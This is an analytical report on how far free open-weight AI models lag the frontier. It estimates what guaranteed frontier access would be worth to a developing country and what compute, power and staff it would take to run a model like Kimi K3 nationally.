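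Cloutier and colleagues also argue that open-weight developers catch up with the first closed model of each new era in half the time it took in the previous one. On their benchmarks, DeepSeek matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and Z.ai passed GPT-5.2 after six. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend. The comparison also uses the first closed model of each era rather than the latest, and by the time Moonshot passed Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

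Followers can also learn from the models themselves, through *distillation*. A developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't have to produce good worked examples itself. This requires only ordinary hosted access, so a closed model can lose part of its lead without anyone stealing its weights. An access bargain that opened a closed model to many more countries would make distillation harder to prevent.

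But distillation teaches a model only the skills that the requests covered, and providers block some requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results at exploiting software. That would make sense, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, while the institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that restrictions on distillation wouldn't decide the balance between open and closed models, since the Chinese developers have plenty of talent and enough compute.

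A third reason is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, so later developers need less of it. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later, scored within 2 points of it and took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and neither figure includes the compute used for experiments. If Moonshot distilled other developers' models, some of its saving came from the compute used to train those models. Even so, the difference is too large for measurement error alone to explain.

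### The case for a widening lead

Compute could still widen the gap between free models and the frontier. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, a closed model from the American company xAI, took roughly 50 times as much training compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5, which took about 1/86 as much compute as Grok 4. A large compute budget seems to help a developer find new methods first, but it doesn't stop others from using those methods later with less compute.

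Interconnects makes a better case for a widening lead. Training increasingly relies on practice at real tasks. Millions of users bring such tasks to closed developers every day, and those developers can learn from what the users accept, correct and complain about. Most developers of open-weight models see much less of how people use their models, partly because other companies host them. Interconnects also expects Chinese developers to run short of funding first, possibly before the end of 2026, and expects the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. Moonshot's November release shows no sign of this effect, but on that timetable it would be too early to tell.

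Benchmarks would probably be slow to show these advantages. Interconnects finds closed models more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, especially for people who keep using them on new kinds of problems. If so, open-weight models could fall further behind in office work even while their lag on public tests stays the same.

### What a constant lag can hide

Even an accurate lag in months doesn't measure how much better the frontier model is, because that depends on how much progress was made in those months. In July, the blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six. That was a smaller lag than before, but he added that "the months are denser now".

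From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained about one point a month on Epoch's index. At that pace, a six-month lag equals a gap of about 6 points. If frontier models improved twice as fast and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would be 12 points, about the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Open-weight developers would have to cut their lag to three months to keep the gap at 6 points.

Progress at the frontier may well have sped up. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it doesn't show that progress on Epoch's index is also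 twice as fast. Open-weight developers can also use AI in their research, though with weaker models and less compute.

AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months.

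If the length of task that frontier models can handle doubles every eight months, AISI's lag of 6 to 10 months means they can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as free models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The lag fell by about a third, but the capability gap didn't shrink and may have grown. This calculation is rough because AISI revised its estimate of a single trend and did not measure two separate periods.

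### Which figure to use

For a general estimate of what access is worth, six months is a reasonable central figure, with three and ten as the limits to test. Six months is Epoch's result under its strict rule and CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2. More specific uses call for different figures:

- For routine work with answers that staff can easily check, such as translating forms or sorting documents, use three to four months. Even that may overstate the practical difference, since both models will usually get the task right.
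- For defending networks, use five to seven months. AISI and Epoch have the most recent and most consistent evidence here.
- For long or unfamiliar work, such as scientific research or building large software systems, use six to ten months. Private benchmarks are the better guide because developers can't train on them so easily.

The lag is about three months longer for a state that refuses to use Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure in December, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

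If the offer includes models the developer hasn't yet released, the assessor should add the time between the end of training and public release. Cloutier and colleagues put this at 218 days for GPT-4. For Claude Mythos, they estimate about 114 days from the end of training until the public could use Claude Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February. On those figures, early access could add four to seven months to a signatory's lead, which is as much as the whole measured lag on cyber tasks.

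## Valuing frontier access for a developing economy

A six-month lead in AI could be worth a lot to a country that exports software and almost nothing to one that mainly wants AI for schools and clinics. Estimates for whole economies don't help much here because they cover everything AI adds, including what free models supply. Dennis and colleagues, for example, cite economists who expect AI to raise growth modestly and others who think far-reaching automation within a decade is worth planning for. The practical way to find the value that free models don't supply is to go through a country's uses of AI one at a time.

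### Pricing only what free models can't do

For each use, an assessor would:

1. Estimate what the use would be worth each year with the best available model, given the staff, devices and connections the country really has.
2. Find the least capable model that does the job acceptably, by testing several on local cases in local languages.
3. Check whether a free model passes the same test. If one does, count only the difference in running costs.
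4. If none does, check whether users can already buy a closed model that passes. If they can, the agreement adds only a lower price and some protection against a later cut-off.
5. Price whatever remains, for as long as free models will probably take to catch up.

A poor country can do the testing in step 2. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers in Rwanda contributed 5,609 clinical questions. The researchers then compared answers from five models, two of them open-weight, with answers from local clinicians.

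Step 5 matters because the advantage is usually temporary. Suppose a new use is worth $100 million a year and free models can handle it six months after closed ones. Access is then worth $50 million, once, because the state would have had the use anyway from the seventh month. The gain recurs only if the frontier keeps making new uses possible. If uses worth *V* a year become possible every year, and free models lag by *L* years, access is worth

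*V × L*

each year. With *V* at $100 million and a six-month lag, that is $50 million a year.

The value of a six-month lead over free models also depends on how soon the state can use it. If a ministry needs 18 months to buy equipment, train staff and change its rules, and can do most of this with an older model, free models will have caught up before it is ready, and the lead would be worth nothing. Competitive uses such as cyber defence are different, because defenders need more capable models as attackers improve.

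### Field experiments with older models

Researchers have run several randomised trials of AI in poorer countries, mostly with models less capable than those now free to download. In the World Bank working paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) evaluated after-school English tutoring at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. They randomly assigned 1,328 pupils to the programme or to a comparison group that got no extra lessons. Over six weeks in 2024, the programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions in which pairs of pupils worked with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot running on GPT-4, while teachers supervised.

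Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, and 0.24 higher on its English questions. A gain of 0.24 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the comparison group took the test. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues allowed for this, but it fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. Some of the gain may come from the extra hours of supervised practice, although the researchers doubt this because human tutoring does little in large groups.

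One estimate puts the extra lifetime earnings from a six-week chatbot tutoring programme at 161 to 260 times its cost of $48 per pupil. This assumes that the gains last through a 40-year career, which seems very optimistic. Even if they did, none of this value would count towards what a deal for guaranteed AI access is worth, because the pupils used a free chatbot and better models are now free to download.

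Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of much stronger models in Sierra Leone. Teachers of 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 pupils in total, took part. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later Gemini 3.0 Pro, in about half of their lessons. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was evaluating its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

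On Epoch AI's capability index, the original GPT-4 scores 126, Gemini 2.5 Pro 147 and Gemini 3 Pro 153. An improvement of more than 20 points came with no visibly larger effect in the classroom. This is weak evidence that models became good enough for this kind of tutoring some time ago, because the two trials differ in subject, length and design. Long-term effects may also be smaller than either trial found. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 American schools, found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

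Business advice has a more mixed record. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an adviser running on GPT-4. The adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit over five months. According to the later journal version, entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while stronger ones may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. A better model might give advice that is harder to misuse, but the experiment didn't test that.

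The largest health trial also had a problem with people not using good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant running on GPT-4o to 52 randomly chosen clinical officers out of 103 at 16 Kenyan clinics. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the assistant but was still not statistically significant. The trial could reliably detect only an effect as large as a halving of failures.

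Clinicians with the assistant did write better notes and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. So the assistant seems to have improved clinicians' work without clearly improving their patients' health, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily change that.

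Most of these results come from models that free ones have since surpassed. Kimi K2.6, a free model from April 2026, scores about 152 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 129 for GPT-4o. Its 26-point lead over GPT-4 is more than three times the average gap between free and frontier models in early 2026. A country could very likely repeat the Nigerian or Kenyan programmes with a free model and do at least as well. It should still test this, because a general index doesn't measure how well a model tutors teenagers in Benin City.

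In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) put 507 clinical questions written by Kenyan nurses to five models and to 51 doctors, most of them early in their careers. Physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. For following medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, and the doctors averaged 2.86. OpenAI's closed o3 led in most categories, but the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma were close behind. Written questions in English are much easier than real consultations, so the results don't prove that patients would do better with these models. But they suggest that a health ministry would gain little from frontier access for this use.

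### What buyers pay for a better model

Buyers' choices also indicate what the extra capability is worth. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy hosted access to many models. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue. They cost about six times as much per token as open models but were only about 10% better on benchmarks.

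Buyers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in these cases would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handles under 1% of that market. Their other methods gave figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

An analyst could read the $24.8 billion as waste, or as the value of qualities that benchmarks miss. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that Nagle accepts some of the buyers' reasons for choosing closed models. Companies build systems around one model and find it expensive to switch, and some have security or regulatory concerns. Other buyers wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. A ministry that is only starting to use AI has no old system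 to replace, so the six-fold price overstates what it would gain from a closed model. But if buyers are paying for reliability, the ministry would benefit from that too.

Buyers have since moved towards open models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026 on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. In early December, the top three models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were "Flash" models, the faster and cheaper kind, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Token shares exaggerate the shift in spending, since buyers send bulk work to cheap models and may keep their most valuable work for expensive ones.

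*Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's automated analysis of list prices for 358 models, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones in November 2026, with no measurable trend since 2023. The analysis compares all closed models with all open ones, so part of the difference reflects quality.

Whether the difference matters depends on how much text a task uses. In the Kenyan clinic trial, the model cost $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient. In the test with nurses' questions, each answer cost between $0.008 and $0.017, whichever model wrote it. At the Kenyan trial's rate, a health service could run a million consultations for about $40,000 in model fees, so free access to a frontier model would save it very little. Free access would save more on long tasks, since AISI paid $12.50 for each cyber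 task with a closed model.

### What people can afford

The table updates Dennis and colleagues' estimate of the cost of AI use as a share of monthly GDP per person. Their 2025 figures imply monthly GDP of roughly $200 per person in India and $106 in Ethiopia. The later rows apply newer prices to the same GDP figures, so they slightly overstate the share if GDP per person has since grown.

| Monthly use and model | Cost | India | Ethiopia |
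|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens in and 1 million out, leading closed model, January 2025 | $18 | 9% | 17% |
| Same use, Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | $12 | 6% | 11% |
| Same use, average price paid for open models, mid-2025 | $0.46 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 million tokens in and 1 million out, Kimi K3.1 Pro | $50 | 25% | 47% |

The third row uses Eastwood's figure of $0.23 per million tokens. That is a little low for this pattern of use, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and buyers usually send far more text than they receive. Still, ordinary chat with a decent free-to-download model now costs very little, even in Ethiopia.

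The last row is closer to how people use AI agents, which call a model many times per task and reread their own work each time. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 83% between January and mid-November, but spending rose 7.6-fold because buyers used many more tokens.

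A guaranteed allowance of frontier tokens could be valuable to people who can't afford agents. But the same money would buy several times as many tokens from companies that host models that are free to download. The allowance is worth its full market price only to users whose tasks need a frontier model.

### Where the last months of capability matter most

The case for paying more is that the most valuable tasks tend to be the newest. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models follow. The sums can be large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than $65 billion after the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. They judged that by August 2026 free models could do many of the same tasks, but Anthropic's customers had evidently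 thought earlier access worth paying for.

Long unattended tasks are the clearest example, because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a frontier model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a free model 98%, and one wrong step ruins the result. Over 100 steps, the frontier model succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the free model 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the real difference is probably smaller.

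The free model can still be the better buy if failures are easy to spot. The cost of each successful result is

*(cost of a run + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success*

Suppose a run costs $10 with a frontier model and $1.79 with a free-to-download one. If checking is automatic, each success costs about $27 with the frontier model and $13 with the free one. If a person has to check each attempt, at $5 of their time, a success costs about $41 with the frontier model and $51 with the free one. The frontier model is cheaper per success once checking costs more than about $2.90 a run. Frontier access is therefore worth most for long tasks that only skilled people can check, and these people are scarce in many developing countries.

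Software exporters do a lot of this work and compete directly with foreign firms that use the best models. A small advantage in speed or quality can decide who gets a contract. But an exporter can usually buy a subscription to a closed model, so guaranteed access mainly protects it from losing that subscription. Lambert also expects open models to stay closer to the frontier in coding than in other areas, because developers can train on public code and check the results automatically.

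In cyber defence, a lead of five to seven months lets defenders find flaws before anyone with a free model can. For widely used software, a developing country gets much of this benefit without signing an access agreement, since the software's maker can use a frontier model and send the fix to everyone. The country needs its own access for systems that nobody else will check, such as a tax portal or the controls of a power grid. The gain depends on what a successful attack would cost, which could be very high for a grid.

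Scientists could also gain from an earlier start, particularly where the first to make a discovery gets the patent. The measured lag is relatively long for unfamiliar research problems. But in a country with few laboratories, most of the ideas a better model produced would have to wait for someone to test them.

The mix of uses can matter more than the average quality of free models. In the earlier example of a state with a GDP of $150 billion, AI added $3 billion a year and a free model supplied 85% of that. Suppose that $2 billion came from routine uses, where the free model supplied 97.5% of the value, and $1 billion from demanding ones, where it supplied 60%. A better model would still add $0.45 billion in total, $0.4 billion of it from the demanding uses. A similar country without those uses would gain only $0.05 billion.

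### Limits that apply to every model

The Nigerian programme chose schools that already had computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures were still frequent. Poorer pupils gained less than richer ones, perhaps because some had hardly used a computer before. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, and Google doesn't expect more capable models to fix this without changes in teaching.

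Institutions also limit the gain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* calls the gap between what models can do and how clinics use them the most critical bottleneck in health AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly.

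These limits reduce the value of AI in general, including the added value of a better model. If only 40% of clinics have reliable power and connections, the country gets at most 40% of the benefit of a frontier model or a free one, and so at most 40% of the difference between them. Such a country would probably gain more from money for power lines than from access to a better model.

This argument is very strong for mass services, which need working equipment and trained staff in thousands of places. It is weaker for a software firm with its own generator or a national cyber team of twenty people. Free models also already do well in mass services. Frontier access could therefore matter a lot to only a fairly small group of firms and agencies, and a country with few of them has little reason to accept burdensome obligations to get it.

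None of the trials above compared a free model with a frontier one in everyday use, so the ratings below are partly inferred. They assume the country can run or rent a good free model.

| Use | What frontier access adds | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| School tutoring | Little | Moderate that tutoring works; weak that better models add nothing, since the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials differ in many ways |
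| Support for clinicians | Little | Moderate for written questions, where free models came close to closed ones; weak for patients' health |
| Translation, forms and office work | Little | Weak; mostly inferred from benchmarks and from buyers' move to open models |
| Advice for small businesses | Little, perhaps some | Very weak; one trial with GPT-4, no average effect and no free model for comparison |
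| Software exports | Some | Weak; inferred from revenue and benchmarks, and most exporters can already buy closed models |
| Scientific research | Some, or much where laboratories are good | Very weak; no field trial in a poorer country among those above |
| Long unattended tasks | Much where checking needs skilled people | Weak; depends on assumed error rates |
| Defending a country's own networks | Much | Good that free models lag; very weak on how much damage the lead would prevent |

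## Counting the chips, power and staff needed to run a free model

Running Kimi K3 as a chat service for five million daily users would take roughly 2,560 of the newest AI chips, 5 megawatts of power and $50–70 million a year. Many middle-income countries could afford that, and a state that doesn't want to own chips can rent the same model by the token. Compute becomes a much bigger obstacle once people use agents, or if the law requires data to stay in a country that has no suitable data centre.

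### Fitting one copy into memory

AI chips run a model quickly only if its parameters are stored in the chips' own fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, says the actual download is 1.56 terabytes.

The storage format explains the difference. Moonshot's model card, reproduced in Dell's *Kimi K3*, gives the format as MXFP4, which stores each parameter in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. The scaling factors raise the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot also kept some parts of the model, including the attention layers, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. These parts account for the rest of the difference.

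The servers also need memory for every conversation in progress. Yotta Labs (2026) suggests planning for about 2 terabytes in total. In practice, one copy takes:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 to 32 |
| B200 | up to 192 GB | 16 |
| B300 | up to 288 GB | 8 |

Yotta Labs calculated the H100 figure and the lower H200 figure, while NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 H200 chips. Lambda ran the model on 16 B200 chips because eight have about 25 GB too little memory to hold even the weights. Openzeka (2026), an NVIDIA distributor, ran it on a single server with eight B300 chips. Volunteers have also fitted it onto eight H200 chips in QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores most weights at 2.5 bits. Because Moonshot trained K3 for 4-bit storage, Yotta Labs doubts that it can be compressed much further, so a ministry should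 test the 2.5-bit version carefully before relying on it.

K3 uses only a small part of this memory for each token because it is a *mixture of experts*. Nearly every one of its 93 layers has 896 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts in each of these layers process every token. Each token passes through 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the model. At about two operations per parameter, that takes roughly 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used the whole model.

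The other experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need them. A chip takes about as long to read an expert's weights for one user as for fifty, so a busy server costs far less per token to run than a quiet one. Openzeka's server produced 101 tokens a second for a single user and 1,759 for 64 users at once. This is probably also why Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked chips for K3, even though eight can hold the model. Spreading the experts over more chips lets each chip serve more requests with the experts it holds.

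### Sizing a national service

Suppose five million people use a national service every day, at 20,000 tokens each. A dozen exchanges can easily use that many, because a chat program resends the whole conversation at each turn. The service then handles 100 billion tokens a day, or 1.16 million a second.

The speed reported in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, 6,083 tokens a second per chip, is too high to use for ordinary chat. It suggests that 190 chips would be enough on average, but the test replays the work of coding agents, which repeats much more text than chat does. The server caches its earlier work on repeated text, so those tokens take very little compute. In the example session in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, 92.6% of the input came from the cache.

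Two other measurements are more useful for chat:

- SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* reports 3,504 tokens a second per chip for single questions of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion parameters per token. K3 uses 3.25 times as many, so it would manage roughly 1,080 tokens a second.
- Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints figures that DeepSeek published about its real service in February 2025. In one day, 1,814 chips on average processed 434 billion tokens, leaving out those from the cache, or about 2,770 a second per chip. DeepSeek's models used 37 billion parameters per token, so K3 would have managed about 985 on the same chips.

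The second figure is too low for the B300 because DeepSeek used older chips, but few governments have engineers as good as DeepSeek's. Planning on 1,000 tokens a second per chip seems reasonable. At that rate, the service needs 1,157 chips on average.

A national service also needs extra chips for busy hours. Most of its users are in one time zone, so it should probably plan for twice its average demand, although DeepSeek's peak server use was only 1.23 times its average. Adding another 10% for breakdowns brings the total to about 2,560 chips, or 320 servers with eight chips each.

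The figures in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* imply about 2.1 kilowatts per GB300 chip, a close relative of the B300, for a total of 5.4 megawatts. SemiAnalysis puts a B300 at $2.26 an hour for the largest cloud companies and $3.00 for an ordinary renter, so the yearly bill is between $51 million and $67 million, or $10 to $13 per user.

The estimate depends heavily on how fully the operator uses the servers. With 64 users, Openzeka measured about 440 tokens a second per chip, including the prompts. At that speed, the same service would cost more than twice as much. An analyst who used the coding-agent speed would budget $11 million, and the service would run out of capacity almost immediately.

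### Agents use far more compute

The coding-agent speed applies to agents, but agents process a lot of text. SemiAnalysis collected 8,271 sessions from Claude Code users and counted 613 billion tokens, an average of 74 million per session. That is about what 3,700 people would use in a day of chat under the assumptions above.

Now suppose 50,000 professionals, 1% of the chat users, each run one such session a day. The table includes the same margin for peaks and breakdowns as before and uses a price of $3 an hour per chip.

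| Service | Tokens a day | Tokens a second per chip | Chips | Power | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat for 5 million people | 100 billion | 1,000 | 2,560 | 5.4 MW | $67 million |
| Same, with poorly filled servers | 100 billion | 440 | 5,790 | 12 MW | $152 million |
| Agents for 50,000 people | 3.7 trillion | 6,083 | 15,520 | 33 MW | $408 million |

Agents for 1% of the users would need six times as much compute as chat for everyone. This estimate may be too high, because the people who shared their sessions were probably heavy users, and 99% of their tokens came from the cache, compared with about 93% in the benchmark's example. Much agent work can also wait until night, and if the operator could spread it evenly over the day, it would need half as many chips. Even then, a state that expects agents to become ordinary office tools should plan for several times the compute that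 chat needs.

### Where the chips are

These numbers are small next to the world's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, the chat service would use 0.04% of that compute.

But very little of that total is in developing countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

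*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, groups countries by the AI chips that customers can rent there from a public cloud. The Compute North has chips good enough for training, the Compute South has chips suited only to inference, and the Compute Desert has neither. In a later count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 33 countries had cloud regions with AI chips, and 24 of them could train models. The difference between North and South matters less for running a free model, because inference chips are enough. The count leaves out private and government data centres, so some states without a public cloud region may still have chips.

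The age of the chips matters more. In NVIDIA's tests, K3 produced 91.3 output tokens a second per GB300 chip and 3.54 per H200, although the H200 set-up served only four users at a time and NVIDIA may not have tuned it as well. A country with a few hundred older chips would do better to run a smaller model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second from each server of eight H100 chips, at about $0.20 per million output tokens.

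The memory that new chips need is also scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. A small buyer ordering 320 servers may therefore pay more than SemiAnalysis' prices or wait longer for delivery.

### Power cuts and engineers

Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, while North Africa, South Africa and Kenya have relatively stable grids, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). A data centre can buy backup power. The chat service would use about 47 gigawatt-hours a year, which costs $7 million at an assumed $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If diesel generators supplied a third of that at $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, the bill would rise by about $4 million, or 6% of the service's yearly cost. Keeping users connected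 is harder, since thousands of schools, clinics and phone masts would each need their own backup power.

The engineers don't cost much compared with the chips. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. A plausible team has 10 employees to fill two such posts, plus perhaps 20 more for the serving software, networks, security and the building. At $100,000 each, these 30 people cost $3 million a year.

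Finding people with the right skills may be difficult, and mistakes are expensive. Openzeka tested a technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them. It nearly doubled the speed for a single user, but with 64 users the same setting cut the server's total output from 1,759 to 717 tokens a second. An operator who left it on would need more than twice as many chips for the same output. According to NVIDIA's instructions for K3, an automatic health check can also restart servers that are merely busy. Staff then have to read the logs to find the cause.

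A small team can run a free model if it already runs similar ones. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company began serving K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, without Moonshot's help. Umans AI had its own servers and software ready, and the free serving programs vLLM and SGLang supported K3 the same day. A ministry starting from nothing would probably need many months, including time to buy equipment.

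### Is compute really the constraint?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that compute comes before other barriers for the Global South. The argument is convincing for training a model but much weaker for running one that somebody else has trained, because a state can use chips in somebody else's data centre abroad. If the data centre is on another continent, the distance adds perhaps a fifth of a second, which hardly matters when the answer takes several seconds to write.

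OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* lists 19 companies that host the model. They compete on price, and if one cuts a country off, the country can move to another. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3 did (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with eight input tokens for every output token, the national chat service would cost $105 million a year. That is more than the $67 million for dedicated chips, but this option requires no building, generators or operations team, and the state pays only for what people use.

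Renting by the token is cheaper for smaller services. A server with eight B300 chips costs $210,000 a year at $3 an hour per chip, however little people use it. The same money buys K3.1 Pro tokens for about 10,000 daily chat users, so a ministry with fewer users has no financial reason to run its own server. Renting is also cheap for agents, because hosts charge little for cached text. A 74-million-token session would cost roughly $18 at Moonshot's prices, compared with $22 on the dedicated chips in the table.

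A government that wants more control can rent a private copy of the model. CoreWeave, for instance, runs K3 on machines reserved for a single customer and charges by the chip-hour. The customer still depends on the host and on the laws of the country where the machines are located.

Moonshot also keeps some control over hosting. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026). Most national telephone companies would exceed that, so a government that wants its telephone company to resell K3 should reach an agreement with Moonshot first or choose a model with a looser licence.

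Smaller models make it much more practical for states to run AI on their own hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. At 4 bits each, its 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB, which fits on one good gaming card.

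Running OLMo instead of K3 reduces the memory needed much more than the arithmetic, because OLMo uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token and so does about a third as much arithmetic per token as K3. A school or clinic can afford its own server for a model like OLMo, but a service for millions of people would still need hundreds of chips. Benchmarks probably overstate what small models can do, for the same reasons that they overstate what free models can do. Still, the classroom and clinic trials mostly used models at the level of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and a small model from 2026 can very likely do the same work.

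*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI (2026)* describes a farmer in rural Kenya getting advice from a specialised model that would run offline on a smartphone, without a data centre. But the farmer needs a phone with enough memory, and IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. The memory shortage caused by building AI data centres makes it harder to run models on phones instead.

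Falling prices also help less than they seem to, because people don't keep doing the same tasks. Gomes cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Yet agents have already pushed up total spending on OpenRouter despite lower prices. A state that mostly needs AI for chat can expect its compute problem to fade within a few years, but a software exporter's could get worse.

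The argument that compute is the constraint is much stronger when a country requires data to stay at home, because that rules out most of the 19 hosts. Even in the EU, which has plenty of data centres, OpenRouter can't currently serve K3 through its option that keeps requests within the region. A country without AI chips at home would have to build its own capacity or go without. Applying strict rules to every kind of data would be very expensive for such a country, but it could process medical and tax records with a small local model and send everything else abroad.

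A lack of compute probably doesn't stop most countries from offering ordinary AI chat. It does limit heavy use of agents, and it limits almost all AI use in a country that bans foreign hosting and has no chips.

### Finding the constraint in a particular country

An assessor can treat the number of people a service reaches as the smallest of several numbers:

*people served = min(people with a connection and a device, people the available compute can serve, people the budget can pay for, people the staff can support)*

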